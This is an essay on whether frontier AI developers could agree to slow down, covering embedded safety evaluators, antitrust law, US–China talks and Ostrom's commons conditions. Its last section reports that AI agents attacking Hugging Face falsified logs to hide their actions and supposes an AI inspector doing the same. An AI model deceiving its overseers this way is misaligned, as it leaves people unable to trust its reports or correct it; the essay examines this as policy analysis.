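The access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they can talk substantively. This will probably make engineers hesitate to report anything awkward.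 OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad of the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Even with full access, so few evaluators could not settle much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks, and Krell answers that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of procedure behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which banks can't do with their supervisors.

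The science of testing models is also weak. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that test results are very hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. An agreement could avoid part of this problem, because an evaluator can check how much computing power a company used, or whether it waited the agreed number of weeks, without predicting how a model will behave. There is no common limit to check yet, and Amodei's speed limits were still proposals in November.

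### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agreed to delay new models could keep selling the old ones without paying to develop the next, and their customers would wait longer for better products.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without looking at their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In March 2026 an article in Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. It also discussed safe harbours, which protect companies from prosecution if they cooperate in approved ways. A later Lawfare article by the same writer called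 a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem, and quoted a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Such guidance would protect joint research better than it would protect a pause. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence because, under the Sherman Act, judges consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI companies defending an agreement to pause would be making nearly the same argument.

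The safer course is for a government to impose the limit. Competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement among companies alone, but American law lets competitors lobby together for a rule even if the rule would restrain trade. The employees' letter and Amodei's proposed law therefore raise much less difficulty. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination need government support. Companies may also use competition law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it deters those that have other reasons to keep going.

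### Companies that are behind, and the company in front

When the leading company pauses, the companies in second and third place gain the most. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that other companies will find it hard to catch up. If so, an agreement between the two would cover much of the danger for a while, but the others would close the gap during a long pause. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that close races are the most dangerous, so a pause that binds only the leaders could lead to a more dangerous race than the one it interrupted.

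A limit that applied to any company at the frontier would deal with this, because trailing companies could catch up but not pass. The leaders would lose some of their advantage. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice it, which is true if every company slows in proportion, but not if the trailing companies keep their speed until they reach the limit. Because they could gain ground this way, their support is weak evidence of restraint. Musk gave up little by offering his endorsement, though Zuckerberg, whose company also trails the leaders, didn't offer one.

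Other critics suspect the leading developers' motives. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares safety rules to a hypothetical approval process for generic drugs, designed by the makers of the original drugs to keep generics off the market. In a post archived by The Code, a writer for Anthropic answers that the company tries to propose rules that burden frontier developers and favour smaller ones, and cites the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law.

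That addresses the complaint about paperwork but doesn't fully address one about pace. A newcomer usually wins customers by offering a better product than the incumbents', but under a ceiling on capability it could only match theirs. Incumbents with famous names and long contracts might welcome that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf thinks the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

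His conclusion seems right to me, but it doesn't defeat the proposal. A selfish company can favour a rule that benefits everyone, as an honest shopkeeper favours laws against short measures. The remedy is for someone other than the company to set the limit. Anthropic's decision to start its next training run in January instead of November suggests that it will accept some delay itself, though one delay of a few weeks is limited evidence.

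### Trump's refusal

A government able to set the limit must also want one. Alberto says Donald Trump refused to slow AI down and repeated that whoever wins AI wins, and that Altman replied, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." The White House accord sets no limit on pace, and NPR took it as a sign that regulation wasn't coming for now.

Trump's officials have nevertheless delayed particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not limit how fast the companies could build new ones. They still show that the government can intervene quickly when it sees a danger to national security.

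Companies could also start without the president. Amodei argues that they should set voluntary standards while legislation catches up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But competition law makes the most important limits the hardest to agree on privately. If Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China will win, as his stated reason suggests, a slowdown that China joined would meet his objection, at least in principle.

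### The United States and China

Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in late September to hold a regular dialogue. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. Trump uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two countries plan to discuss systems that surpass people at everything.

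In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and said they were still setting up the warning channel.

A warning channel is useful even between countries that are racing. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A government that could explain that an attack was an accident might avoid retaliation. But each country would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be. Each would also have to rely on the other to admit its incidents. Chris McGuire, a former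 American security official, thinks the September summit may already have produced nearly as much agreement as the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

Nothing in the arrangement limits what either country builds. To agree on limits, each would need to verify what the other was doing. Training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Inspectors would have to go inside, and both governments would worry about what the inspectors might learn. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Those inspectors could count missiles, whereas anyone who steals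 a trained model's weights can copy them onto a few disks.

The countries would also have to believe that the agreement wasn't a trap. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei wants coordination with China while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips, because more chips would let China close the gap and make the race tighter. But keeping the controls takes away the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for inspections, and without something in return, China would have little reason to sign.

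### Ostrom's conditions for governing a commons

Treaties and national laws both put an authority above the parties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that people who share a resource can often manage it without such an authority. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that Garrett Hardin's pasture was open to everybody and had no rules, while most of the pastures, forests and fisheries Ostrom studied belonged to communities that made and enforced their own rules. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries.

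One of Ostrom's cases resembles the bay with ten boats. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for named fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. If someone took a good spot out of turn, the man whose turn it was would soon find him there, so policing took almost no effort. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to meet eight conditions. Garrido-Merchán applies them to data, computing power and models that groups hold in common. The right-hand column of the table shows how they apply to the race between frontier developers, which is a harder case.

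| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly met: few companies can train the most capable models, but newcomers can enter and published weights spread widely |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute | Not met: developers share no rule on pace |
| A say in changing the rules for most people they affect | Not met: the public carries the risk and has little say |
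| Monitors who answer to the users, or are users themselves | Beginning: a few evaluators, on terms each company negotiates |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Not met for speed: state fines cover disclosure and broken promises |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met between rival developers |
| Governments that let the group organise itself | Doubtful under competition law |
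| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Partly met: companies, states and the US–China dialogue, with few links between them |

Some of these failures matter more than others. Developers could write a rule and a disputes procedure within months if they wanted to. Mild penalties for first offences are harder to borrow from fisheries. They suit a fisherman who sets one net too many in a bay that will recover, but a developer's first serious breach might be the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

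The deepest problem may be who counts as a member. Ostrom's fishermen suffered when they overfished, so a rule that suited them also protected the fish. A club of AI companies would keep the gains among its members but spread much of the danger to everyone else. Even the common rule in Gan's model leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe, because it serves the companies' joint earnings. Most people outside the club would presumably call that reckless, and they would need governments to give them a say.

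### Whether AI could make agreement cheaper

AI might help with some of this by reducing the time and money that bargaining takes, as it might for the ten boat owners. Even the village down the coast could then take part, with an AI assistant negotiating for hundreds of households.

Cheaper negotiation matters little to frontier developers, which are half a dozen rich companies with excellent lawyers and can already afford to negotiate. They lack a way to check one another without giving away secrets, and AI could offer a new way to do this. Two rivals might let an AI inspector read both sides' code and training records and report only whether either had broken the limit. They could then delete the inspector, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen.

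Both rivals would have to trust the inspector, however, and the companies best able to build one are the companies it would inspect. VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, and an inspector that did the same would be worse than none. A developer could also use AI to disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary work. Researchers may solve these problems, but they are much the same problems that make people want a slowdown, so an AI reliable enough to police the agreement may arrive only after the years when developers most need one.
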